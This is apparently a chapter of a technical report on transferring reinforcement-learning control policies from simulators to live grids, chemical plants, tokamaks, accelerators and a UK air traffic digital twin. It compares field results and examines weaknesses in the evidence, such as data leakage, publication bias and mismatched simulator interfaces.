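Language-model agents have rarely been used to control live equipment, so nearly all the field evidence on transfer comes from RL policies. Few grids and plants have connected an RL policy to their equipment, and the companies involved publish little detail. Fusion and accelerator laboratories have moved policies from simulators to real machines more often. Those machines differ from a refinery or a grid, but the researchers who run them report more of what went wrong.

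### The Jiangsu grid control centre

In November 2019, the grid company of Jiangsu province in eastern China installed an RL agent in its control centre. The agent worked on a high-voltage network of 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the network from the EMS and chose a voltage setpoint for each power plant. It had to keep voltages between 97% and 107% of nominal, keep every line within its limit, and cut losses by at least 0.5%.

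The developers trained it with the power-flow program that the control centre's operators already used, which they ran on snapshots from the company's EMS. The training data had therefore passed through the same meters and network model as the live data, which removes many of the observation differences described earlier. But the program only calculates the steady state the grid reaches after setpoints change, so it does not represent a power plant that receives a new setpoint late or does not follow it.

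Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the developers collected 7,249 snapshots. They report that the agent's controls were valid in 99.41% of them and that losses were 3.6% lower on average after it acted. At least one voltage was out of range in 1,019 snapshots. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

The remaining 0.59% is about 43 snapshots. At most five of them can be the partly corrected voltage cases, and the developers do not describe the others. At a rate of 0.59%, a full day of 288 snapshots would average 1.7 invalid decisions. A control room could tolerate that if it caught them, and it could probably catch most by running each proposal through the power-flow program before anyone carried it out.

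The counted actions probably did not change anything on the grid. The developers describe their evidence as numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment, and say a pilot project for closed-loop voltage control was still under way. That pilot covered a small zone and switched capacitors and reactors instead of adjusting generators. The agent most likely ran on live data in shadow or advisory mode while the power-flow program calculated what each action would have done. The 99.41% would then be a simulated score on real data. This is better evidence than a score on invented data, but it cannot account for cases where a generator rejected or capped its setpoint.

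The split between training and test data raises another doubt. The developers added two more copies of the data, shuffled everything and put 80% into a training set and 20% into a test set. If all three copies of each snapshot went into one pool, the chance that a test snapshot had an identical copy in the training set was $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. Even without the copies, shuffling would put snapshots taken five minutes apart on opposite sides of the split, and a grid changes little in five minutes. Training on December data and testing on January data would have been a much harder test. The 99.41% figure describes real-time use and may not come from the shuffled test set, but the developers also updated the training twice a week during that period. They do not say how many of the 7,249 decisions came from a policy that had not yet trained on the snapshot in question.

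The data also include only 7,249 snapshots for the 12,096 five-minute slots in the 42-day period, or 60%. The developers do not explain the gaps, but they extracted their data from snapshots for which the power-flow calculation had converged (found a solution). Some gaps may therefore come from failed calculations, and others from ordinary interruptions in data collection. Unlike interruptions at random times, failed calculations could bias the result, because they are more likely when the grid is under stress or the model has the wrong layout, which is when operators most need help.

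Later work on Chinese grids does not show whether such an agent can act on live equipment. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), written partly by grid staff in Zhejiang province, tests its agents on planning cases. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses recorded data from the East China grid. Three of its agents solved every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively, which would not have been apparent from the frequency results alone.

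### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented closed-loop case in industry is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned it until ENEOS Materials took over the business in April 2022. The column has to hold its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and a sudden rain shower can disturb it. The plant had tried to automate the two valves involved with its DCS and with more advanced process control, but both failed, so operators moved the valves by hand.

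The supplier of the DCS, Yokogawa, proposed an RL algorithm that it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) and its later account of the project, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describe these stages:

1. Engineers built a simulated column from the plant's design information, and the algorithm trained on it.
2. They ran the resulting policy on past operating data and examined how it behaved when problems had occurred.
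3. They ran it on live data. Experienced operators judged its proposals and typed the valve positions into the DCS themselves.
4. They connected the policy to the DCS through a standard industrial data interface (OPC), left the plant's interlocks in force and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

The project took 18 months, and the policy then controlled the column in closed loop for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It set the valve positions directly, without a conventional control loop. Yokogawa reports that the products met the standards for shipment and that people mostly just had to monitor. At first, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have stopped it and returned to normal operation at any time.

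Yokogawa supplied the control system and the interface software, and a subsidiary supplied the simulator. That probably avoided many of the mismatches that arise between one company's simulator and another's equipment. The last stage might be harder at a plant with a wider mix of suppliers.

After a scheduled shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and 40% less steam use than under manual control. The 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. Manual control is also a fairly weak baseline because, as the plant's own staff point out, operators cannot move two valves at once all day. The comparison doesn't show how a conventional controller designed on the new simulator would have performed.

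Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the policy survived changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after modifications during the shutdown. The later account describes a new version "with even higher stability", which engineers had modified using data from the first run and which went into service in April 2022. Both accounts could be true if the old version would have worked and the engineers improved it anyway. If the later account is right, however, most of the near-year of operation tested a policy already modified with data from the real column. The 35-day first run would then be better evidence of transfer from the simulator, and there would be less support for the claim that ENEOS Materials kept one policy through plant changes.

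The plant still uses the system. It keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the staff want to reach 2%.

### Fadhili and other plants

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Fadhili, a Saudi Aramco gas plant. Several agents using the same algorithm control the unit that removes acid gases. The unit washes the gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs the acid gases, then heats the amine with steam to recover it. The engineers again trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and evaluated them before connecting them to the existing DCS and its safety functions. They extended the agents' control in three phases until it included the core process.

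Initial results were 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electric power use and far fewer manual interventions by operators. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa doesn't give the length of the trial or the comparison period, so the savings could partly reflect a different gas composition or season, although it says they held despite changes in ambient conditions. Trade coverage provides no independent check, as *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* in Gas Processing News repeats the announcement almost word for word.

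Yokogawa has made the technique part of a standard product. Its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its control system with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026. More plants can now try RL control without building their own interface. The release is evidence of the supplier's confidence but does not add a new field result.

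The German company Evonik was more cautious at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, where operators review the AI models' recommendations before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that were built from more than a million precalculated simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds. At one distillation process, daily steam use fell by 6% on average after a dashboard went into service in late 2024. Evonik's researchers published the method and the result in a journal, so they are better documented than those in either Yokogawa announcement. The 6% is smaller than the savings at Yokkaichi or Fadhili, but the processes and baselines differ too much to attribute the difference to closed-loop control. Evonik is now working on sending the models' results to the control system automatically.

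The RL agents that Trane Technologies tested on live cooling equipment had learned from operating records. Their success shows that RL can run such equipment, but it is little evidence that agents can transfer from a simulator. The home-heating agent trained in a digital twin did transfer to a real house, although a house can tolerate errors that a chemical plant could not.

### Fusion experiments

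A tokamak confines a hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic fields. If the control system loses the plasma, the experiment ends within a fraction of a second and the forces can damage the machine. Researchers first used deep RL to control a tokamak's magnets in work published in 2022, on the Swiss machine TCV. *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* (2022) discusses that work as a case study and lists some of the difficulties. The developers did not know some physical parameters in advance, so they had to train the agent on a range of values, and the real system required each action within 50 microseconds.

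A follow-up on the same machine, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), improved the training but reports that better results in simulation do not always lead to better results on the tokamak, because errors in the simulation model dominate past a certain point. Policies also transferred less well to tasks that differed more from the one they were trained on. In simulation, they performed better after a large change in the plasma's current than after a large change in its position.

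Training on varied conditions widens the range in which a policy works, but that range is still limited. For the American tokamak DIII-D, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes training episodes that start with different plasma temperatures and coil currents up to 100 amperes above or below their usual values. Outside the conditions varied in training, the policy still works, but less precisely.

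The plasma in the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U is vertically unstable, so any displacement grows unless a coil pushes the plasma back. In one series of 251 discharges (single runs of the machine), 95 ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to set the coil's voltage 10,000 times a second, in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. They built the training simulator from recorded discharges and updated its equations every 10 milliseconds to follow the changing plasma.

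Before training, the researchers replayed two recorded discharges with the tokamak's ordinary controller in the loop. With ideal measurements, one of the simulated plasmas tended to escape control, although the real one had only oscillated. The simulation resembled the experiment once they multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added noise in which each error resembles the one before. These changes corrected the signal that the controller receives and left the equations for the plasma's motion unchanged. Without them, a policy would have been trained on a plasma that behaved quite differently from the real one.

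They then trained the policy on one reconstructed discharge and tested it on another, with noise, a one-millisecond delay and voltage limits. They compared the policy with two conventional controllers. PID, the standard method on this machine, responds to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) calculates the best response from a simplified model. They also tested the LQR and the policy with an added integral term, which accumulates the error over time and keeps correcting until the error disappears.

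| Controller in simulation | Time-weighted position error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| RL policy | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| RL policy with integral term | 3.06 | 30.3 |

The LQR settled at the wrong height because its model did not match the new discharge and it had no way to correct a constant offset. The RL policy had a milder form of the same weakness. Adding one line of conventional control theory reduced the policy's error by almost 80%, more improvement for the effort than most of the elaborate transfer methods described earlier can offer.

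On the real tokamak, the policy took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable each time. It had control only during a preset window, which lasted 200 milliseconds in one example, and the standard controller ran the rest of the discharge. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing PID controller's, with less effort from the coil. The transfer succeeded, but the policy's total time in control was very short.

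Researchers at DIII-D wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre, but they had no accurate simulator for this task. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past discharges and used them as the simulator. They used a different network for each training run so that the policy could not rely on the errors of one.

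The networks had learned from smooth rotation profiles that scientists compute after an experiment. A live controller has to use a noisier real-time estimate. The team tried to train a simulator on the real-time estimates, but it learned poorly because the signal varied too much, so they added a little random noise to the policy's inputs instead.

In a live discharge, the policy responded to changes in the target by adjusting the particle beams and gas supply in physically sensible ways, but the rotation stayed off target by a consistent amount. Near the centre, the rotation also jumped for reasons the researchers could not find, and later drifted back without intervention from the controller. The policy tracked the target much better when they repeated the experiment in their simulator. They attribute the differences mainly to the change in data source. Their simulator also had no actuator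 delays, and some of the heating equipment and beams did not respond properly during the session.

An integral term like the one on EXL-50U might reduce such an offset, but it would only remove the error in the estimated rotation. If the real-time estimate is biased, the true rotation would still be wrong. Sonker and colleagues suggest a method from robotics, in which the training algorithm has access to the smooth profile while the policy must act on the noisy one. They also warn that their records span more than a decade of upgrades, so some do not reflect the current machine.

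### Particle accelerators

Accelerator operators adjust dozens of magnets to steer and focus a beam. Much of this work is tuning, in which they change some settings, look at the beam, and change the settings again. A policy has seconds to decide, the physics is well understood, and a poor setting usually wastes beam time without breaking anything. Under these conditions, several simulator-trained policies have worked on the real machine without further training, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* documents.

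- At CERN's AWAKE experiment, a policy trained only in simulation corrected the beam's path to within 2 millimetres in one or two steps. A policy trained on the machine itself did no better and had needed half an hour of beam time.
- At ARES, a German linear accelerator, a policy tuned the beam about ten times faster than two experienced operators, who ended with a slightly smaller error.
- At COSY, a German storage ring, a policy matched the operators' results in much less time.
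- At the superconducting accelerator CAFe II, another corrected the beam's path in about a tenth of the time that experts need.

The ARES team applied domain randomization to two things the policy cannot measure, the properties of the incoming beam and the exact positions of the magnets. The COSY team also used domain randomization in *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The ARES policy outputs changes to the magnet settings rather than absolute values. A magnet's field depends partly on its earlier settings, so the same setting can produce different fields, and a policy that makes small changes can observe the result and adjust.

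Tests at ARES also provide one of the few direct measurements of how much an RL policy's advantage shrinks between the simulator and the real machine. The researchers compared the policy with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no training and builds a statistical model of the machine while tuning it. In 300 simulated trials, the policy's typical final error was about a tenth as large. In 22 trials on the real accelerator, the policy still did better in most trials, but by a smaller margin. A laboratory that had seen only the simulated result would have overestimated the benefit of the months of work on a simulator and a reward. The researchers recommend Bayesian optimisation for machines that engineers often rearrange.

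Accelerator simulators tend to leave out the measurement system. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes its simulations of CERN's Proton Synchrotron as very accurate, but they did not include measurement noise, the distortion instruments add to the signal, or variations in the beam arriving from the accelerators upstream. The team therefore added artificial distortions and variations to the simulated profiles to make them resemble real measurements. The researchers on EXL-50U also had to correct their simulated data, even though they had modelled the plasma well.

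Drift is the other recurrent problem. CERN researchers trained agents for a different task at AWAKE, setting up the electron line. When new, the agents needed only a handful of steps, while numerical optimisers needed up to a few hundred. Weeks or months later, they needed more steps or never reached a good setting, because the relation between settings and beam had changed. A team at the American synchrotron NSLS-II refitted its learned model to the current state of the machine before using it, and reached an alignment error of about 1 micrometre, compared with 5 for the standard correction. The team has shown continuous refitting over long runs only in simulation.

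Fast feedback is harder to transfer than tuning. For a magnet power supply at Fermilab, researchers trained a policy on a neural network that imitates the accelerator's response. On that network, the policy scored roughly twice as high as the existing controller, and it ran on a chip that responds within microseconds. They tested the chip only on a bench, so it is not known how much of the advantage would remain in the working accelerator. At the German storage ring KARA, researchers avoided the transfer by training on the ring itself, with a complete decision every 2.8 microseconds. Every version they trained damped the beam's oscillations faster than the commercial system. Training directly on a distillation column isn't feasible in the same way, because the effect of an action may take hours to appear and bad batches cost money.

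### Failures that stay unpublished

Nobody can estimate a success rate from these cases, because failed trials are less likely to appear in print. Let $p$ be the share of field trials that succeed, $a$ the chance that a team publishes a success and $b$ the chance that it publishes a failure. The share of successes among published trials is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose teams publish 90% of successful trials and 10% of failed ones. If 40% of all trials succeed, 86% of the published ones will be successes. If 80% succeed, 97% will be. A reader with a dozen published cases could hardly tell whether the true success rate was 40% or 80%.

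The pattern of reported problems suggests that companies publish fewer of their failures than research laboratories do. The persistent offset at DIII-D, the agents that stopped working at AWAKE and the shrinking advantage at ARES were all reported by laboratories, which can still publish a paper about an instructive failure. The announcements about Yokkaichi and Fadhili report no failures. Perhaps there were none worth reporting, but suppliers trying to sell a product and customers protecting their reputation have little reason to list them. The nervous phone calls at Yokkaichi became public only in a later success story.

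Some projects end too early to be counted as failures. At Yokkaichi, the policy had to pass checks on past and live data before it could control a valve. If another plant's policy fails one of these checks, the engineers return to the simulator or give up, and they don't announce the failure. Only a small share of RL building-control studies reached a real building, which is consistent with this pattern, though money and access to buildings probably explain much of it.

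A published trial can also report only selected results. The Jiangsu figures cover 60% of the time slots, and the detailed EXL-50U comparison covers seven of more than ten discharges. There may be good reasons for both choices. To address this problem, medical researchers register trials before they start, so that others can ask what happened to them. Grid and plant operators could also register a trial before they connect an agent, stating the period, the baseline and what will count as an intervention.

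### What the successful cases have in common

All the successful agents have narrow tasks. The Yokkaichi policy moves two valves, the EXL-50U policy sets one voltage, and the accelerator policies adjust a limited set of magnets towards a target that instruments can measure. None has to decide which problem to work on, which an operator must do during an alarm flood.

Slow dynamics help transfer but are not essential. The liquid level in a column changes slowly enough to leave time to notice a mistake, whereas a plasma moves within milliseconds. Control of plasma position still transferred well because researchers can calculate the electromagnetic forces accurately and had recordings to correct the simulated measurements. Plasma rotation, on the same kind of machine, has no comparably accurate model, and the policy controlling it missed its target. This single contrast suggests that model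 quality matters more than process speed.

Existing safety systems also limited what a bad policy could do. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili the agents ran with the plants' ordinary interlocks active, and on EXL-50U the standard controller took over again at the end of each window. A good result in such a setting depends on both the policy and the safety layers. The steam savings would look the same if an interlock occasionally blocked a dangerous valve movement, so a company that publishes savings should also publish how often the safety functions intervened.

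These shared features may not explain the successes. Engineers choose easy, well-protected tasks for first trials, so failed trials probably had the same features, though only the unpublished cases could show how often. The published cases also leave out the most demanding tasks. None of these agents switched lines on a live transmission grid or managed a plant emergency, and agents for air traffic control are still in simulator trials. Even a year without a failure sets only a loose upper limit on how often rare failures occur.

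| Case | Simulator | Live connection and authority | Duration | Baseline | Result | Reported problems | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu grid, 2019–2020 | Operators' power-flow program with EMS snapshots | EMS data; probably shadow or advisory mode | 42 days, 60% of time slots | Grid before each action | Valid controls in 99.41% of snapshots; losses 3.6% lower | About 43 invalid decisions | Developers, with funding from the grid company |
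| ENEOS Materials column, from 2022 | Plant simulator built from design information | OPC link to the DCS; closed loop on two valves | 35 days, then nearly a year | Manual control | 40% less steam for holding the level | Operators asked whether to stop it | Supplier and plant owner |
| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | Simulator of the plant | Existing DCS; closed loop | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | None | Supplier, with a statement from Aramco |
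| Evonik distillation, from 2024 | More than a million precalculated simulations | Operator dashboard; advisory mode | Since late 2024 | Steam use before the dashboard | 6% less steam a day | Not stated | Company researchers |
| EXL-50U tokamak, 2026 | Model reconstructed from recorded discharges | Position signal and one coil; closed loop in a preset window | More than ten discharges | PID | Similar accuracy with less coil effort | Offset in simulation until the integral term | Developers |
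| DIII-D plasma rotation, 2026 | 25 networks trained on past discharges | Real-time estimates; closed loop on beams, gas and heating | One discharge shown | Same policy in simulation | Followed changes in the target | Constant offset, unexplained jump, equipment faults | Developers |
| ARES accelerator | Beam simulator with randomized hidden conditions | Beam measurements and magnets; closed loop | 22 live trials | Bayesian optimisation | Better in most trials | Smaller advantage than in simulation | Developers |

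## How closely the simulator's interface must match the live one

In some field cases, the simulator and the live interface were unusually similar. The Jiangsu agent trained on snapshots from the same EMS that later supplied its live data, and at Yokkaichi one supplier and its subsidiary provided both the control system and the simulator. Most projects lack this advantage. Copying a whole control room is expensive and slows training, so engineers have to decide which features of the interface to reproduce and how closely.

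Project Bluebird, a British research project on air traffic control, has documented many of these decisions. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace. They have built a digital twin of the high-altitude airspace that NATS controls from its London Area Control Centre. AI agents direct simulated aircraft in the twin by issuing clearances, which are instructions to a pilot, for example to climb to a certain level or fly a certain heading.

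### Five levels of match

A simulator can match a live interface in the format of its data, the meaning of that data, its timing, its refusals and errors, or its software. Each row of the table gives a failure that the previous row's match would not prevent.

| What matches | Example of a failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| Data format: the fields, their order and the type of each value | The agent's software stops because an altitude arrives as the text "FL350" instead of a number |
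| Meaning: what each value and command refers to | The agent has learned that "250 knots or greater" means exactly 250. The pilot flies 280 and closes on the aircraft ahead |
| Timing: when data arrive, when commands take effect, and whether the system waits for the agent | The agent plans for 30 seconds. The simulator paused meanwhile, but a real aircraft at 480 knots has moved four nautical miles |
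| Refusals and errors | A pilot declines a descent, but the agent has already cleared another aircraft to the level it expected to be free |
| Software: the control room's own programs, in the same version and with the same settings | The live system records "descend when ready" as "descend now" by default. A simulator written from the specification records it correctly, so the agent has never seen the mistake |

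Two of these examples are based on Bluebird. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin treats a clearance for "speed greater than" a value as "speed equals". It also describes the mislabelled descents as a common error in the operational records. A simulated aircraft that follows such a record starts descending too early, so the team uses radar data to measure when the pilot began to descend, and corrects the label.

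The levels do not always come in this order. A simulator may reproduce every refusal and still pause while the agent computes its next action. The data and the commands can also match at different levels, for example when an agent reads from the company's real state estimator but sends commands to a simple solver. Even identical software can behave differently if the training copy has different alarm limits, gives its users wider permissions or runs on a faster server.

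### The same API with different behaviour behind it

An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls a program accepts and the format of its replies. If the simulator and the live system have the same API, an engineer can move the agent from one to the other without changing its code, but the two systems may still differ in most other respects.

According to Project Bluebird's *The REST API for BluebirdATC*, users of the released software can load a scenario, advance the simulation by a chosen interval, read the current state, submit actions to individual aircraft and save logs. An operations room could offer equivalents of the last three calls but not the first two, because nobody can load a traffic situation into real airspace or move time forward on request.

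Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on those two calls. The project also provides training environments that follow Gymnasium, the usual Python interface between an RL algorithm and a simulator. Project Bluebird's *bluebird-gymnasium* lists five artificial sectors to train in, where a sector is the block of airspace that one controller manages. An engineer could put the same interface in front of a live radar feed by making each step wait for the next update. The agent's code would run unchanged, but the aircraft would keep flying while the agent computed, and a slow agent would miss updates that it always received in training.

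Simulated aircraft can also behave differently when the interface stays the same. Bluebird's twin can calculate flight paths with its own model, which the team fitted to recorded flights, or with BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, using a week of descents by Boeing 737-800s. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute with the twin's model and 1,009 with BADA, although the API and the clearance were the same. Controllers have to keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally, so an error of 1,009 feet per minute would use up the whole vertical separation in one minute.

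The documentation for an earlier version of Project BlueBird's software describes an API that handles communication with several air traffic simulators, starting with the open-source BlueSky. A shared API saves programming work, but an agent trained on one simulator may still perform worse on another.

Engineers can check for these differences with contract tests, in which a program sends requests to a system and checks the replies against agreed rules. Keane and colleagues include such tests among the checks the twin's API needs. The rules usually cover format, but they can also cover behaviour. A grid company could send the same forbidden, repeated and late commands to its simulator and to a spare installation of its control system, then compare the replies, the resulting switch positions and the response times.

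### Ways to get a match

The easiest way to match the live interface is to write an adapter, a program that translates between a research simulator's format and the live system's. For Grid2Op, an adapter might rename the data points, delay the measurements, and turn a bus split into the sequence of switch operations that a substation needs. An adapter keeps most of the simulator's speed, but it reproduces only the live system's behaviour that its programmers knew about and had time to copy. It also cannot add detail that the simulator lacks, such as individual breakers when the grid model contains only buses.

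An operator training simulator that runs the control room's own software reproduces many of the live interface's quirks, because the agent's data pass through the real state estimator and its commands go through the real permission checks. Engineers have to connect the agent through that software, though. If the agent reads flows from the simulator's internal database because that is easier, it bypasses the software and loses the main benefit of using the training simulator.

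In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real controller, such as a substation relay, to a computer that simulates the grid. The relay receives simulated currents and voltages and responds as it would in the field, with its own interlocks, timers and firmware faults. The agent's commands pass through the relay, so if it rejects a command in the test, it would also reject that command on site. The simulation has to run in real time because the relay's timers do. Engineers can instead emulate the controller by running its software on an ordinary computer. Many emulated controllers can run side by side, and if their clocks are simulated too, they may run faster than real time. Emulation leaves out the physical inputs and outputs, where some faults arise.

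A one-way feed of live data from the control room to the agent has the right format, meaning, delays and errors by definition. However, the agent can't practice sending commands, because it gets no response to them, and engineers can't repeat a situation or request a rare one.

These choices greatly affect training time. Pepper and colleagues write that methods such as RL need many thousands of hours of simulation. Their twin runs at about 10 times real time for the whole London Area Control airspace, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 hours of experience would take on one copy of each system.

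| Source of experience | Match of the data | Match of the commands | Speed | Time for 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator with an adapter | What the adapter copies | What the adapter copies | 10 to 200 times real time, if as fast as Bluebird's twin | 2 to 42 days |
| Training simulator with control-room software | Close | Close, apart from the simulated equipment | Often about real time | 417 days |
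| Physical controllers in the loop | Close for the devices included | Close for the devices included | Real time | 417 days |
| One-way live data | Exact | None | Real time, without repeats | 417 days |

Running twenty training simulators in parallel would cut the time from 417 days to 21, but the company would need twenty installations and their licences. If the simulators used physical controllers, it would also need twenty sets of equipment.

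### Training in a fast simulator and testing in a faithful one

Because the faithful systems are slow, engineers can use them mainly to check an agent that has learned elsewhere. A reasonable procedure is this:

1. Replay the same recorded commands in the fast and the faithful simulator, compare the results, and correct the fast one.
2. Train in the fast simulator, with randomized delays, missing data and refusals.
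3. Freeze the policy and run it in the faithful simulator on scenarios it has not seen.
4. Trace each failure to a feature that the fast simulator lacks, add an approximate version of that feature, and train again.
5. Run the final policy on a set of scenarios that nobody used in the earlier rounds.

The last step matters because choosing policies by their test scores is a form of training. If a team tries thirty policies in the faithful simulator and keeps the best, that policy's score is partly luck. Picking the highest score favours policies that got lucky, just as training favours policies whose scores a simulator inflates.

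Thousands of short tests are practical even in real time. A thousand half-hour tests take 500 hours, or three weeks on one machine. That is only 5% of the 10,000 hours of training, though it might be enough to fine-tune a policy that already works well.

Bluebird's digital twin has to reproduce the exercises run on the simulator at NATS's training college, so that agents face the same problems as trainee controllers. To test this, Pepper and colleagues took 31 practice exercises, each of which trainees had completed 32 times, and reissued the trainees' clearances in the twin at the same moments. Every six seconds they measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the college's simulator. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The average error in every exercise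 was well below both limits.

Averages can hide individual aircraft that fall outside the limits, so Carvell and colleagues also counted these in three exam exercises. There were none in the first, 2.1% of aircraft in the second and 7.9% in the third. The researchers checked by hand that these aircraft had neither created nor removed a conflict.

The comparison covers only what trainees did, and it leaves out aircraft that received clearances the twin does not yet use. An agent may give combinations of clearances that no trainee would try, and the two simulators could differ more on those. Engineers could reduce this risk by replaying the agent's clearances in the college's simulator and measuring the errors again.

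### How Bluebird's twin represents the live system

At any time, a researcher can choose one or more sectors for the agent to control. Aircraft outside those sectors follow recorded or live flight paths. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the twin begins to simulate its motion, and a simple pilot model carries out the agent's clearances. This simulated pilot can respond late, and researchers can make it misunderstand an instruction.

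The twin also withholds information that a controller would not have. It moves aircraft according to one wind field but gives agents only a forecast. An agent with access to the true wind could time a crossing precisely in training but would lose that precision in live operation. The twin also varies flight paths at random, because real aircraft differ in weight and pilots descend in different ways. Pepper and colleagues expect agents trained without this variation to learn the exact simulated paths and cope badly with real traffic.

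Radar updates arrive about every six seconds, and the twin rounds the times of both aircraft positions and clearances to these steps. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles between updates, which is tolerable when the required separation is five nautical miles. Keane and colleagues want the connection between agent and twin to respond within one update if possible. They also want each message to carry the right simulation time and be protected against loss and duplication.

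Live data need separate software because their sources and formats differ from those of the historical records. For example, the twin can use a weather reconstruction for a past day that combines forecasts with later observations, but in live operation it has only the forecast. An agent tested on historical days would therefore face larger wind errors on live data, unless the historical tests included errors of that size.

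### How Bluebird defines sufficient fidelity

The team is building an assurance case, a structured argument that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Evidence supports specific claims, which together support this overall claim. Accuracy is how closely the twin agrees with recorded data. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace, and Keane and colleagues divide fidelity into three parts.

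- Completeness is whether the twin represents everything relevant. It still lacks holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and conditional clearances such as a speed to adopt 12 miles before a certain point.
- Resolution is whether it represents each thing in enough detail. The six-second steps and the spacing of the wind grid belong here.
- Plausibility is whether anything violates a physical law or expected behaviour. An aircraft that descends more slowly than UK rules allow would fail this test.

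The division is useful because each part needs a different remedy. Using finer time steps will not add a missing holding pattern, and completing the list of clearances will not stop a simulated aircraft from accelerating impossibly fast.

The thresholds depend on what the twin is for. In the college exercises, errors must be too small to change the conflicts. When a language model generates practice scenarios from a simple request, it must pass every benchmark, because an agent would otherwise train on the wrong situation. For real traffic, the twin's average prediction must at least beat BADA's. The team has set no fixed limit for the spread of the twin's random flight paths.

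The BADA threshold is practical but weak, since a model can beat the industry standard and still be too inaccurate for a particular agent. An average error of 566 feet per minute in a descent may not matter if the agent leaves generous margins, but it could mislead an agent that plans to pass 1,000 feet below another aircraft with no extra margin.

The case has four stages: the data, the virtual environment, the predicted flight paths, and the connection with the agents. The team compares the twin's data with the real world, then compares each of the next two stages with the output of the stage before it. This helps to locate errors, but errors that are acceptable at each stage can add up. If each of these three stages can misplace an aircraft by one nautical mile, the total error can reach three nautical miles.

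Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin has been assured for its intended use. They present the case as an outline of the evidence they still need, and expect operational use to require stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes and attention to the worst errors instead of the mean. They also leave open whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agent. There is good reason to doubt that anyone can, because training tends to lead agents to a simulator's errors, and an error that one agent never encounters may determine what another learns.

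### An exam that had to run in real time

Bluebird's agents have taken a version of the exam for trainee controllers. An agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report. A certified assessor then grades the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The developers have not had these exercises for practice. The exam leaves out radio speech, so the agent sends its clearances through the API.

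In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation companies, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed the exam. Cannon attributes the failure to a lack of processing power, not to the agent's logic, and says the team will make the code faster and enter the agent again.

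The case shows that a timing requirement can change the agent itself. If the simulator had paused for each decision, the agent could have looked further ahead. To meet the time limit, its developers had to shorten its horizon, which in effect made it a different controller. Scores from a version with unlimited time would have been a poor guide to the performance of the version used in the exam. The problem here was too little time to use the information, unlike in the reactor example, where the delay made the information out of date.

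The evidence for Cannon's explanation is incomplete. A convincing test would run the same agent through the same exercises twice, once with the clock running and once with the simulation paused during planning, and have instructors grade both runs without knowing which was which. Cannon does not name the agent, and it cannot be identified from the published grades because both agents in the January 2025 round were graded unsatisfactory in planning.

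| Agent and exam round | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

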